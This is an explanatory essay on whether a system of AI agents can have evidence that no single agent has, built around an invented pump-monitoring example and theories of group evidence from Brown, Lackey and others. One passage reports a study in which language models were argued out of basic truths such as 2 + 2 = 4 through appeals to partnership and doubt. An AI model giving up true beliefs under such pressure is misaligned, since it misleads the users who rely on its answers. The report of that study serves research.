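# Can a group of AI components have evidence that no single component has?

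## What would it mean for a group of AI components to have evidence?

A person's evidence is, roughly, the set of propositions she has available to reason from, and it bears on what she is justified in believing. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have begun to ask what the evidence of a committee, a company or a government would be, and whether it is anything beyond the evidence of the people in it. The same question arises for an AI system with several components, each of which is a model, agent or module. Can the system have evidence that none of its components has?

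In an invented example, three AI agents (programs that use a language model to read information and act on it) look after a pump and a pipe. Agent A reads that a valve has been closed since 10:00. Agent B reads that the pipe exceeds its pressure limit whenever the valve has been closed for twenty minutes with the pump running. Agent C reads that the pump has been running since 9:00. Each agent also has the current time, 10:25.

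The valve has been closed for twenty-five minutes and the pump has run the whole time, so B's rule entails that the pipe is over its limit. No two of the three facts are enough to show this. Without C's fact, the pump might be off, without A's, the valve might be open, and without B's, nothing connects the valve and pump to the pipe's limit.

The case comes in four variants, which differ only in what joins the agents to one another.

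- *No link.* The agents run on separate machines, and nothing can pass between them.
- *Unused link.* A channel connects the agents, and any of them could ask the others what they have read. None has.
- *Collector.* A fourth agent reads all three facts and concludes that the pipe is over its limit.
- *Direct trigger.* Each agent raises a flag when it has its fact, and a fixed circuit stops the pump when three flags are up. No component represents the conclusion that the pipe is over its limit.

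The collector variant is easy to settle because the collector is itself a component, so once it has drawn the conclusion, the group no longer has anything that every component lacks. Hardly anyone would say that the unlinked agents jointly have evidence, any more than they would say it of three strangers on three continents. The unused link is harder, because the agents could reach the answer in a short exchange, but the pipe may burst before that exchange happens. With the direct trigger, the pump stops when it should, although no component could report why.

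### Evidence and who has it

Evidence matters because it affects which beliefs and actions are justified. In *Group evidence*, Brown (2022) gives the example of someone who receives evidence that some mushrooms are poisonous. The evidence affects whether she is justified in still believing they are harmless and in feeding them to her children. Brown makes the same point about a government whose evidence indicates that its new policy is harming the environment. In the pump case, the corresponding question is whether the system is justified in letting the pump run.

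A proposition can be true, relevant and written down nearby without being anyone's evidence. Suppose a patient's blood-test result is in a sealed envelope on her kitchen table. The result bears on what is wrong with her, but she does not possess that evidence until she opens the envelope. Much of the dispute about groups is over what it takes to possess evidence.

Many philosophers accept a doxastic (belief-related) constraint on evidence. A proposition is part of a subject's evidence only if the subject has the right attitude to it, such as knowledge or justified belief. Suppose a traveller dozing on a platform hears an announcement that his train will leave from the other side of the station, but takes none of it in. On this view, the change of platform is not part of his evidence.

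According to Timothy Williamson's thesis, known as E=K, a subject's evidence is exactly what the subject knows. A woman who knows that she left her keys in her coat can reason from that fact. If she only has a hunch that she left them there, she can reason at most from the fact that she has the hunch.

Knowledge is also factive, so one can know only truths. If the shop shut at noon, nobody knows at one o'clock that it is open, though people may still believe it, because belief is not factive. E=K therefore implies that all evidence is true. If agent A's reading is wrong and the valve is in fact open, A never had the evidence it seemed to have.

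A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. For example, if someone reads the time off a clock and then hears that the clock stopped yesterday, they lose their reason to believe it is that time. Defeaters complicate the pump case because they, too, can be scattered across a group. If a fifth agent has read that the valve sensor is faulty, combining the group's information weakens the conclusion instead of establishing it.

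Accounts of group evidence are mainly divided into summative and non-summative ones. On a summative account, a group's evidence is a function of its members' evidence. The function might include whatever any member has, or only what most members have. Suppose one parent knows when the film starts and the other knows how long the drive takes. A summative theorist works out the family's evidence only from what each parent has. A non-summative account denies that any such function exists, so a group may have evidence that no member has, or lack evidence that every member has.

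In The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a jury case that people use to support the non-summative side. Every juror has heard reliable hearsay that someone saw the defendant fleeing with blood on his clothes, but the judge has ruled it inadmissible. Going by the admissible evidence, the jury justifiably believes he is innocent, but no single juror does, because the hearsay defeats each juror's justification for that belief. Lackey does not accept the theory that usually goes with the case. She takes a middle position, treating groups as epistemic agents in their own right whose justified beliefs still depend on those of their members.

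Unlike the pump agents, the jury gets its justified belief by leaving out evidence that every juror has. If the case works, it shows that a group and its members can differ in what they are justified in believing, but it is not an example of a group with more evidence than its members have between them.

### Two claims that are easy to run together

"The group has evidence that no component has" can mean two things. The possession claim is that some proposition is part of the group's evidence but not part of any component's evidence. The support claim is that the group's combined evidence supports a conclusion that no component's own evidence supports.

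The pump case bears on them very differently. The three facts, *a*, *b* and *c*, logically entail the conclusion *q* together, though none of them does alone. This is true in all four variants, and it would be true even if the facts belonged to three people who had never heard of one another. So logic establishes most of the support claim, but calling the evidence the "group's" also requires showing that *a*, *b* and *c* form one body of evidence that belongs to one subject.

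The possession claim requires more, because a system can have evidence for *q* without having *q* itself as evidence. A detective may have clues that point to the gardener. On E=K, the proposition that the gardener did it becomes part of her evidence only when she knows it, and she can then use it to work out where the money went. By the same standard, the pump system has *q* as evidence only if the system knows *q*.

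One quick argument from the support claim to the possession claim uses conjunction. No agent has the proposition "*a* and *b* and *c*", but if the group has each part, and having the parts means having the whole, then the group has a proposition that no component has. The step from parts to whole is fairly natural for one person, though people do sometimes fail to combine what they know. For a group, it assumes what is in dispute, namely that there is a single subject that combines the parts. On a strictly pooled account, a proposition is the group's evidence only if it is some member's, so the step fails and the possession claim is false by definition. The same account makes the support claim true of the pump agents, at least if it counts them as a group. Anyone who offers the pump case as proof that groups have extra evidence therefore has to say which claim it is supposed to prove.

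The example is simple because it uses entailment. Weaker evidence gives support in degrees. A's fact alone might make high pressure slightly more likely, so we would need a threshold for support that the combined evidence reaches and no single component's evidence does.

### Kinds of system, and where each holds its information

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that training adjusts the numerical weights on the network's connections, and that a mechanism called attention lets the model combine information from different parts of the text it is given. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) distinguish the weights, which last, from the activations, which are the network's temporary states as it processes a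 particular input. A system that contains such models can keep information in several places.

| Place | What it is | In the pump example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Numbers that training sets, identical in every copy of the model | That pumping against a closed valve tends to raise pressure |
| Context window | The text that a model can take into account at one time | The line about the valve, once agent A has read it |
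| Tool output | What a sensor, search engine or other program returns to an agent | The raw reading from the valve sensor |
| Shared store | A file, database or message board that several components can read | A log in which the three agents write down their facts |

A model receives tool output only through its context window, and the surrounding software may shorten that output first. A shared log can contain *a*, *b* and *c* even when no agent has read more than its own line. This is a version of the unused link case, and it resembles the case of the envelope on the kitchen table. Under the doxastic constraint, only something with attitudes such as belief can have evidence, so the log can't have it, because a file has no attitudes.

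In an agent pipeline, several agents do different parts of a task and pass messages or files to one another. The pump agents are an example. Each agent has its own context window, so it has no access to what another has read until something passes that information on. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) mentions a system called S-Agents, in which agents share out tasks within a tree-shaped organisation under a leading agent. The leading agent would be a natural collector. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) suggests that multi-agent systems could develop collective intelligences, for instance through decentralised debate. This is a forecast, and it leaves open what evidence such a collective would have.

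*Who Knows Who Knows?* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes to study how language-model agents might approach common knowledge, which is nearly the opposite condition. In common knowledge, everyone knows a fact, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In the paper's scenario, the agents coordinate over a key and a door by talking to each other. The pump agents may well have common knowledge of the time, but they have no fact about the pipe in common.

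In an ensemble, several models answer the same question and a program combines their answers by a vote or an average. The models normally receive the same prompt and differ in their weights. An ordinary ensemble for the pump would give each model all three facts, so the facts would not be scattered across the models.

A mixture-of-experts model looks like a group mostly because of its name. It is a single language model in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called "experts". For each token, a small learned function called a router scores the experts and passes the token's current activations to the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is the sum of those experts' outputs, each weighted by its score. The experts have no context windows and exchange no messages, so nobody could give the valve log to one and the pump log to another. Training does store information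 across the experts' weights, and a stored fact may well depend on several experts, with no single one sufficient. But an expert is more like a patch of brain tissue than a member of a committee, so it is a poor candidate for having evidence in the first place.

### Can a single model know anything?

Under E=K, agent A has evidence about the valve only if A can know things, and people who study language models disagree sharply about that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) sums up one exchange. Yildirim and Paul credit the models with "instrumental knowledge", a grasp of statistical connections that allows useful predictions without the grounded, conceptual understanding that people have. Other cognitive scientists, including Goddu and colleagues, replied that the models "don't know anything" in the human sense and that saying otherwise misleads people about the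 technology's limits. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) notes that developers train the models at every stage to predict tokens. It argues that if the models have implicit beliefs at all, these are about correlations between tokens, in which case any beliefs agent A had would be about the word "valve" rather than the valve itself.

Millière and Buckner call a close relative of this reasoning the redescription fallacy. A system's training goal doesn't fully describe what the system does afterwards, and developers also train chatbots further, on goals other than prediction. The standard example is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein report that classifiers given only the model's activations identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 percent.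 When researchers altered the activations to flip a square, the model's next move changed to suit the altered board. So a model trained only to predict moves can come to represent the board. Othello is a very small domain, though, and Millière and Buckner add that later work found a patchwork of local rules inside the model rather than a single coherent procedure.

A system can represent something without believing it. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world. They leave open whether the models have beliefs, mainly because a small change in a prompt can change what a model does, and a belief should guide behaviour more steadily than that.

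Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this steadiness directly. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They used some of the answers to infer a supposed degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, and used that number to predict the other answers. They required the chance of each action to only rise or only fall as the number rises, because without some such restriction one number could encode any behaviour. The predictions ranked the answers correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time for highly capable models, and much less often for weaker ones.

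In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 out of propositions such as 2 + 2 = 4. One approach was to get the model to agree that it and the user were partners and that partners share beliefs. Another was to get it to concede that its convictions were only statistical output, so it couldn't be sure of them. In some conversations, models reversed or suspended their judgement, though some of the newer ones held out longer.

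These results are compatible. Smolin and Wilder asked questions without pressuring the model, whereas Sokol and colleagues searched for a way to make it give in, and finding one does not show how often models do so. People also give in to pressure about things they know. This matters in practice for a pipeline because the pressure could come from another agent. If B can persuade A to abandon the valve reading in a few friendly turns, A's belief about it is too weakly held to count as knowledge on most accounts.

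Several writers stand between the camps and want better tests or a more modest notion. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2025) reject arguments that models cannot have beliefs and treat the matter as empirical, but they found that classifiers meant to detect what a model takes to be true did worse than chance on negated sentences. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) require a belief-like internal state to track the truth, cohere with other such states, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the model produces. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that models can acquire tacit knowledge, roughly an inner structure that causes and explains a range of performances.

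It is also unclear who the believer would be. Agents A, B and C may all run on copies of one model. If beliefs belong to the base model, the three agents are one subject, and it is a mistake to treat them as separate components that could each lack evidence. Smolin and Wilder made the problem testable by letting a model reason for a while, splitting the conversation into branches, and comparing the beliefs they found in each. Beliefs shifted appreciably as the model reasoned, which is some reason to assign them to the individual running instance. Goldstein and Levinstein consider a similar idea, that each session produces a separate agent. This idea fits the pump case, where the relevant facts are in three context windows and not in the shared weights.

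If a running model can know things, then the fact that the valve is closed is A's evidence in the ordinary sense, and theories made for juries and governments apply to the pump agents with little adjustment. Whether the system has any evidence beyond what its components have is then the same open question as it is for groups of people.

Suppose instead that no model knows or believes anything. Given E=K, or any doxastic constraint, none of the three agents has evidence. On a summative account the system has none either, because its members have no evidence to add up. A non-summative account could still grant the system evidence, all of which would be evidence that no component has. The possession claim would then be true, but in an odd way, and it would need an independent defence, because most reasons for doubting that one model knows or believes anything apply equally to three connected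 models. DuVall's (2026) master's thesis, *The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models*, argues that language models cannot contribute to a group's understanding on either a deflationary account, which reduces the group's state to its members' states, or an inflationary one, which does not.

Two grounds for doubt leave some room for a group to have evidence that no single component has. One is the objection that a language model has no contact with the things its text is about. The pump system has sensors on the valve and a switch on the pump, but a sceptic who counts these as contact for the system must explain why they don't count for the agent reading the sensor. The other is Goldstein and Levinstein's objection that agents start each session from a blank slate. A shared store keeps its notes between sessions, so the agents and the store together come closer to having lasting beliefs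 than any agent does alone.

We can also discuss evidence without using the word "know". *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that language models have beliefs but still assesses their outputs by the evidential warrant the system possesses. Millière and Buckner's two conditions on representation can serve as a working test of what a system has in this weaker sense. A state must carry information about something, and the system must use that information. Three raised flags meet both conditions because they carry the information that the pipe is over its limit, and the circuit uses it to stop the pump. But the circuit's output wire also meets them, and it is part of a single component, so the direct trigger begins to look like a very simple collector. To keep the variants distinct, we need a stricter condition, that a component represents the conclusion only if it can reason from it to other things,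 such as whether to warn the engineer or open a second valve. The wire doesn't meet this condition because it can only stop the pump.

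## Is a group's evidence everything its members have?

The simplest view is that a group has whatever evidence its members have. *Group belief and direction of fit* (Brown, 2023) sets out the two main ways to make this view exact.

- *Pooled evidence.* A proposition belongs to a group's evidence if and only if at least one member has it as evidence.
- *Shared evidence.* A proposition belongs to a group's evidence if and only if most members have it as evidence.

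Brown finds it too strict to require that every member have a proposition as evidence before the group can have it. If one minister hasn't read the briefing on unemployment, it would be odd for the whole government to lack the evidence that unemployment is falling.

The two accounts give very different results for the pump. Agent A alone has *a*, B alone has *b*, C alone has *c*, and all three have the time. On the pooled account, the system has all of these propositions, and together they entail *q*, that the pipe is over its limit. The shared account requires most of the agents to have a proposition, so the system has only the time and any general knowledge the agents have in common, which is less evidence than any of its agents has.

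Adding a collector hardly helps the shared account. Once the collector has read the three facts, only two of the four agents have each fact, which is not a majority, and only the collector has the conclusion. So on this account the system still lacks the evidence that the pipe is over its limit, although one of its components has worked this out and may be about to stop the pump. Counting agents suits an ordinary ensemble, whose models all receive the same information, but it suits a pipeline badly because a pipeline's agents are meant to look at different things. An engineer can also easily change the result by copying agents. If the system has no collector and runs five copies of agent A instead of one, five of its seven agents have *a*, which becomes the group's evidence although no agent has learned anything new about the valve.

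The pooled account has the opposite weakness. It gives the same result in all four variants of the example, provided the agents form a group. Anyone who thinks a link between the agents affects what evidence the system has must therefore include that link in the definition of a group or give up pooling.

The possession claim is false on the shared account, as it is on pooling, because the group's evidence includes only what some component has. The support claim can still be true on the shared account, as one of Brown's cases shows.

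### Ten detectives and a late train

Ten detectives are investigating a murder, and all believe that Bill, a local criminal, is guilty. Six propositions bear on the case. One incriminates Bill, and all ten detectives have it. Eight have each of the other five.

| | Proposition | Detectives who lack it | What they cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | Bill has confessed, and his fingerprints were on the victim's wallet | None | |
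| *s* | The murder took place at Edinburgh Waverley station at 11:00 | 1 and 2 | That it happened later, or somewhere else |
| *t* | Bill was in Inverkeithing, a town outside Edinburgh, at 10:25 | 3 and 4 | That he was already in Edinburgh |
| *u* | Local trains leave Inverkeithing for Waverley at 0, 20 and 40 minutes past the hour and take ten minutes | 5 and 6 | That a train left just after 10:25 |
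| *v* | The Aberdeen to London train, due at Inverkeithing at 10:30, was thirty minutes late | 7 and 8 | That all the trains were on time |
| *w* | When that train is thirty minutes late, so are the local trains | 9 and 10 | That the local trains were on time anyway |

All ten also know that the train is the fastest way into Edinburgh. Brown holds that the six propositions and this background knowledge together entail Bill's innocence, but as they stand they don't. If every local train is thirty minutes late, the 10:00 leaves at 10:30, and Bill can catch it and be at Waverley by 10:40. A small change repairs the case if we suppose that only trains due after 10:30 are delayed. Then the 10:20 has gone by the time we find Bill in Inverkeithing, the London train doesn't arrive there until 11:00, and the 10:40 leaves at 11:10, so he cannot have been at Waverley at 11:00.

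With that repair, all six propositions are the team's evidence on both the shared and the pooled accounts, but no detective has all six. Each has a confession, a set of fingerprints and a flawed alibi, so each detective's own evidence may well point to Bill's guilt while the team's evidence clears him. The pump agents merely fail to reach a conclusion that their combined evidence supports, whereas the detectives have good individual reasons to believe the opposite of what their combined evidence supports.

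Brown uses the case against the combination of shared evidence and a summative account of group belief, not against shared evidence alone. On the summative account, a group believes what most of its members believe, so the team believes that Bill is guilty. (If one believing member were enough, a group would believe both *p* and not-*p* whenever its members disagreed.) But beliefs, unlike desires, are supposed to fit the world, and a believer should be disposed to revise them when the evidence goes the other way. On the summative account, the team's belief responds to evidence only through ten people who each respond to their own evidence, and nothing makes it respond to the team's evidence.

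### Dr X keeps quiet

Brown makes the same argument about pooled evidence with a shorter story. Everyone in a university department believes that Dr X will be its next chair, because it is her turn and she is obviously competent. Then the principal of the university tells Dr X that she will not be chair, because the principal wants her to take on a different role. On the pooled account, the department now has a defeater for its belief, and its evidence supports the conclusion that she will not be chair. But Dr X tells nobody, so her colleagues still believe that she will be chair, and on the summative account of belief, so does the department.

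The natural defence is that people also hold on to beliefs against their evidence. Some believe conspiracy theories, and nobody has time to review everything they know. Brown replies that the department's failure is different, because the department has two simple pieces of evidence and one bears on the other in a straightforward way.

This reply is good but perhaps not decisive, because individual people also sometimes fail to connect simple things. Nagel (2023), in *New Frontiers in Epistemic Evaluation*, points out in another context that an irrational person can draw on clashing beliefs held in separate compartments. A defender of summative accounts could treat the department as a mind of that sort. But such compartments are a defect in a person, whereas they are normal in a group, because what each member knows stays separate until somebody speaks.

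One could also keep pooled evidence and change the account of belief. A group might believe whatever plays the part of a belief in its behaviour, however few members believe it. Brown thinks this combination is unstable because of the doxastic constraint, the requirement that a group have the right attitude to its evidence. If the group's attitudes are not a function of its members' attitudes, we should not expect its evidence to be a function of its members' evidence.

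We can recreate Dr X's situation in the pump example by adding a fifth agent that reads that the valve sensor is faulty but isn't connected to anything else. Under the direct trigger, three flags go up and the circuit stops the pump as before, although the system's pooled evidence no longer supports the conclusion that the pipe is over its limit. Brown describes how human groups remedy this by giving all the evidence to one person or computer and letting the result settle what the group believes. In the pump example, that means adding a collector and making sure the fifth agent reports to it.

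### A contract nobody has heard about

Other objections apply only to pooling. Brown, who argued against summative accounts in *Group evidence*, imagines that she has just signed a contract to move to another university and has told no one. Her departure is part of her evidence, so if evidence pools, it becomes part of her department's evidence as soon as she signs. If the department kept planning her courses for next year, it would then be ignoring its own evidence. That criticism seems harsh, since her colleagues have no way of knowing she is leaving.

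Pooling also conflicts with the doxastic constraint, and E=K shows how. Suppose one member knows *p*, so that *p* is her evidence. By pooling, *p* is the group's evidence. By E=K, the group must then know *p*. But one knowing member is not enough for group knowledge if the group knows only what most members know, and it isn't enough on the usual non-summative accounts either. So we have to give up either pooling or E=K. (If evidence need not be true, pooling brings contradictions as well, since one member may have *p* and another not-*p*.)

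We can keep both by saying that a group knows whatever any member knows. This is less implausible than the same claim about belief, because only truths can be known, so two members can never know contradictory things. But it would mean that the department knows about the contract, which was the original objection. The shared account doesn't have this problem. If a group knows what most of its members know, E=K implies that its evidence is what most of them share, though this leaves the pump system with little more evidence than the time of day.

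A more promising defence is to pool only the evidence that members have as members. This excludes the contract, which is Brown's private business, but includes anything she learns as an examiner. Silva (2017), in *Justified Group Belief Is Evidentially Responsible Group Belief*, proposes a related limit. A proposition is part of the group's evidence only when enough of its "operative" members, those who help settle what the group believes, have it as evidence. The number needed depends on the group, and sometimes the leader alone is enough.

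Restricting the pool to what members know through their roles solves the case of the secret contract but not the case of Dr X. The principal spoke to her about who would run the department, so her information is clearly departmental. It stays in the pool, yet it still doesn't affect what the department believes. It can also be hard to say whether a member knows something privately or in her role. If the colleague with the secret contract also draws up next year's teaching timetable, her departure bears directly on a job she does for the department.

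The boundary is often clearer for AI pipelines, because designers give each agent a task. Agent A's task is to read the valve, so a stray calendar entry in its context window doesn't go into the pool. A defender could add that an agent acting in its role learns things on the system's behalf, so the system has the attitude the doxastic constraint requires. That is a strong claim about group knowledge. It implies that the unused-link system knows *a*, *b* and *c* before the agents exchange any messages, though it does not yet know *q*.

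### Lackey and the museum guards

Jennifer Lackey has not given an explicit account of group evidence, but her account of justified group belief seems to need one, probably pooled evidence. She holds that a group justifiably believes *p* if and only if it meets the following conditions.

- *Justified members.* A significant percentage of the operative members justifiably believe *p*.
- *Coherent bases.* The grounds on which they believe it form a coherent set when added together.
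- *Full disclosure.* Suppose the members disclosed all their relevant evidence and reasoned about it as their individual and group duties require. Nothing would then come to light that, added to those grounds, left *p* insufficiently probable.

A significant percentage can range from a single dictatorial member to the entire group. The other two conditions come from a pair of cases about 100 museum guards and a famous painting.

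In the conflicting case, every guard justifiably believes that one of the guards is planning to steal the painting. Guards 1 to 20 have evidence that only Albert is planning a theft, guards 21 to 40 have evidence that only Bernard is, and the rest have grounds that conflict with these. Lackey judges that the group is not justified in believing that one of the guards is planning a theft, and the coherence condition gives the same result.

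In the non-conflicting case, someone has stolen the painting, and every guard justifiably believes that the thief was a man. Twenty believe that the thief came out of the men's bathroom, twenty that he had a goatee, twenty that someone greeted him as "Sir", twenty that he had a baritone voice and twenty that his name is William. These grounds are compatible, but each set of twenty also has evidence against another set's grounds. The guards who rely on the bathroom have evidence that the goatee was fake, the guards who rely on the goatee have evidence that the bathroom was a family bathroom, and so on around the group. Lackey argues that if the guards told one another everything, they would have no reason left to think that the thief was a man, so the group's belief is not justified even though every guard's is.

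The disclosure condition also covers evidence that members ought to have had. Silva gives an example based on one of Lackey's, in which three detectives spend ten minutes investigating a supposed art theft and find strong evidence that it happened. If they had spent five more minutes, they would have learned that the curator had moved the painting for an exhibition. Their combined evidence supports the claim that the painting was stolen, but they are not justified in believing it, because they should have kept looking.

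In a review of Lackey's 2021 book *The Epistemology of Groups*, Dunn describes Lackey's view as a middle position between the summative and non-summative extremes. Critics have objected to each part of this compromise.

Silva argues that a group can be justified even if none of its members are. He imagines a jury with good evidence against a defendant, including a motive, earlier threats, eyewitnesses and fingerprints on the weapon. Each juror privately relies on tea leaves to conclude that this evidence makes guilt likely, so no juror's belief is justified. In the jury room they all leave out the tea leaves and reason properly from the evidence to a guilty verdict. Silva concludes that the jury is justified although no juror is. He holds that the discussion need not make the jurors' private beliefs justified too, because a person can recognise a good argument without coming to hold the belief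 because of it.

Nagel questions Lackey's demand for coherence, which applies to group belief in general as well as to justified group belief. Half of an anti-vaccination group might think that a vaccine is only salt water, and the other half that the disease is harmless. Nagel sees a case for saying that the group irrationally believes the vaccine doesn't prevent serious illness. This is a reason to drop coherence as a condition on group belief, but not on justified group belief.

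Full disclosure also has difficulties. It depends on what would happen if the members talked, and Silva notes that Lackey doesn't say how long they would talk. If they might easily have found a very sophisticated argument against *p*, but in fact would probably miss it, calling them unjustified now seems too strict. Nagel worries about how the members are chosen. A tobacco company could fill its board with people who have seen only the studies that make smoking look harmless, and full disclosure among them might reveal nothing alarming. Pooled evidence has the same problem, since whoever chooses the members also chooses which evidence is pooled.

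Dunn raises a further difficulty using the example of a group of security advisers who agree that a foreign country is stable, some mainly because of its economy and others mainly because of its politics. If the economy then worsens, it is unclear whether the group has received a defeater for its belief. Dunn's point is about group belief, but it also creates a problem for pooling. Pooling the advisers' evidence determines which propositions the group has, but not how much weight each one deserves, and the advisers disagree about that.

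### Whose counterevidence is it?

If evidence pools, evidence that only twenty guards have affects whether the group is justified, because it is the group's own evidence and defeats its belief. On the shared account, none of this counterevidence belongs to the group, since only a fifth of the guards have any given piece of it, so the account can't explain its effect in the same way. If every justified belief counts as evidence, the shared account even makes it part of the group's evidence that the thief was a man, because all 100 guards justifiably believe it.

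Lackey can't comfortably adopt pooling, though. She rejects the idea that a group's knowledge is the sum of its members' knowledge, and it would be strange to accept the same idea about evidence. In a conference talk, Kang (2026) raises a related objection, arguing that Lackey's position is inconsistent. Lackey holds that a group believes something only if a significant percentage of its operative members do, but she also allows that evidence that only a minority has can sometimes be the group's evidence. Kang argues that these claims conflict given the widely held requirement that a subject's evidence must be something the subject takes to be true.

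Applied to the museum, the argument is that if the fake goatee is part of the group's evidence, the group must take the goatee to be fake. But only twenty guards in a hundred believe that it is fake, so on Lackey's account of belief the group doesn't believe it. The objection succeeds if taking something to be true means believing it and if twenty in a hundred is not a significant percentage. Lackey could question either assumption. On her view, what counts as significant varies from group to group, but if a fifth is enough here, the group will also believe that the thief had a goatee, because another twenty guards believe that.

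One could avoid the charge altogether by saying that the members' evidence affects the group's justification without being the group's evidence. Silva suggests something like this in a note. If a physicist tells you that there is conclusive evidence for a theory, her evidence affects what it is rational for you to believe, even if you couldn't understand it. You don't possess the evidence, but you stand in the right relation to someone who does. The guards' evidence might affect their group's justification in the same way.

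### The argument from testimony

Brown considers whether a principle about testimony could support Lackey's argument. According to a traditional principle, a hearer can get a justified belief from what a speaker says only if the speaker is justified in believing it. The corresponding transmission principle for groups is that a group can justifiably believe *p* on the basis of its members' opinions only if the members' combined evidence justifies *p*. If this principle is true, the guards' counterevidence matters whether or not the group possesses it.

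But Lackey herself is a leading critic of the principle about speakers and hearers. In one of her counterexamples, a creationist teaches evolution accurately and reliably without believing it, and her pupils come to know it. In another, Millicent has good eyesight, but a scientist has misled her into thinking that an experiment made it unreliable. She still believes what she sees, although the scientist's statement is a defeater for those beliefs. She tells her friend Bradley what she saw but doesn't mention the scientist. Bradley has good reason to trust her and no defeater, so his belief is justified although hers is not.

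Brown argues that if a hearer can be better placed than the speaker, a group can be better placed than its members. She tentatively sketches an alternative account on which a group's belief is justified when most members are reliable testifiers, the group is a reliable consumer of their testimony, and the group has no defeater. On this account, if each guard reports only that the thief was a man, and no one mentions the goatee or the bathroom, the group could be justified in believing that the thief was a man even though the guards' combined evidence doesn't support that belief.

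Brown's argument works against anyone who accepts Lackey's views on testimony, but the analogy is weak in two places. First, Millicent's eyesight is good, and what the scientist told her is false. But if the goatee really was fake and the bathroom was for families, the guards were drawing conclusions from bad grounds and may not have been reliable testifiers. Second, Bradley and Millicent are separate people, and he isn't answerable for what she keeps to herself. The guards, however, observe on the group's behalf, and reporting what they see is presumably part of their job. It is at least reasonable to hold that a group has no right to a conclusion that its members could have overturned by doing that job.

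Hart (2017), in *Attitude Aggregation for Democratically Structured Groups*, also treats testimony as the right input, but develops the idea differently. He imagines a "Steward", a rational agent whose only evidence is the honest testimony of the group's members. If the members have equal standing, the group's attitudes are those the Steward could rationally have. The Steward is similar to a collector, but it is imaginary, so nobody has to build it. Its conclusion about the theft should depend on whether the guards testify only to their conclusion or also to the goatee, the bathroom and their doubts about each. The approach therefore leaves much unsettled about what members' testimony includes.

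Brown holds that a group's evidence is not a function of its members' evidence at all, so accounts that define it as the members' pooled evidence or their shared evidence both fail. *Groups as epistemic and moral agents* (2024) extends this non-summative approach to other features of groups.

### Lackey's conditions and the pump

Lackey's account applies to the pump only if we treat software agents as members. One option Nagel considers for Google is similar: counting systems such as Google Maps as operative members. She thinks Google knows where she had dinner one night, because she used its browser and maps to find the restaurant, but she doubts that any of its staff have a belief about it.

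Suppose we do that with the pump agents, and grant that they can have justified beliefs. In the unused-link variant, no agent believes that the pipe is over its limit, so the condition about justified members fails. The disclosure condition is met, since full disclosure would make the conclusion certain. Koscholke (2020), in *Justified Group Belief, Group Knowledge and Being in a Position to Know*, finds the same pattern in a password whose parts are spread over a company's employees, and takes it as a reason to reject the condition about members. Under Lackey's conditions, however, the pump system has no justified belief about the pipe. The result is the same with the direct trigger, because still no agent believes the conclusion, even though the pump stops.

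The collector changes this because it may be the only operative member if its conclusions determine what the system does. One agent would then be a significant percentage of the operative members. The collector believes *q* on a single coherent basis, and disclosure would turn up no evidence against *q*, so the system justifiably believes that the pipe is over its limit.

We can now add the fifth agent, which has read that the valve sensor is faulty but has told no one. The collector is still as justified as before on the evidence it has, but the system is not, because full disclosure would reveal the fault. Silva's account could give a different verdict, since an agent that isn't operative adds nothing to the evidence that counts. The verdict would then depend on his other requirement, that the group form its belief responsibly, and it is hard to call a system responsible if its designers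 gave the collector no way to receive reports of a faulty sensor.

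## Must a group's evidence be true?

The pooled account gives a group whatever evidence any member has, so if every member's evidence is true, the group's is too. The pool is then also consistent, because truths can't contradict each other, and anything it entails is true. If E=K holds for the pump agents, their pool therefore contains only truths, and the pipe really is over its limit. Shared evidence is always part of the pool, so it is also true if every member's evidence is.

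Non-summative accounts don't guarantee that a group's evidence is true. Anyone who wants that guarantee has to require truth directly, for instance by holding that a group's evidence is what the group itself knows (E=K).

Suppose instead that evidence can be false, perhaps because a justified belief is enough. Agent A's sensor reads "closed", so A justifiably believes that the valve is closed. A new agent, D, watches a second sensor on the same valve that reads "open", so D justifiably believes that the valve is open. The pool now contains a contradiction, and in classical logic a contradiction entails everything. Since the pool entails that the valve is closed, it also entails that the valve is closed or the pump is on fire. But the pool entails that the valve isn't closed too, so it follows that the pump is on fire. The same steps prove that the pump isn't on fire. The pool therefore supports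 every conclusion and doesn't help decide whether to stop the pump.

A conflict can also be harder to spot. Suppose D has a pressure gauge instead of a valve sensor, and the gauge shows that the pipe is under its limit. Any three of the four agents' propositions are consistent, but all four together are not. A program that compared the reports two or three at a time would not detect the conflict.

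### Keeping contradictions out

The most direct remedy is to let only truths into the pool. Under E=K, either A or D never had the evidence it seemed to have, so the contradiction never arises. But this gives the agents no way to find out which reading is false. Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes (2025) similarly argue in *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)* that agents whose knowledge is fallible can't separate what they know from what they merely believe, so they can't choose to share only their knowledge. An engineer also can't build a filter that admits only truths about the valve without an independent way to check the valve.

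Another remedy is to record more cautious claims. "Sensor 1 reads closed" and "sensor 2 reads open" can both be true, so the pool stays consistent. But the pool then no longer entails that the pipe is over its limit. That conclusion also requires the premise that sensor 1 is right, and the agents may be only partly confident of that.

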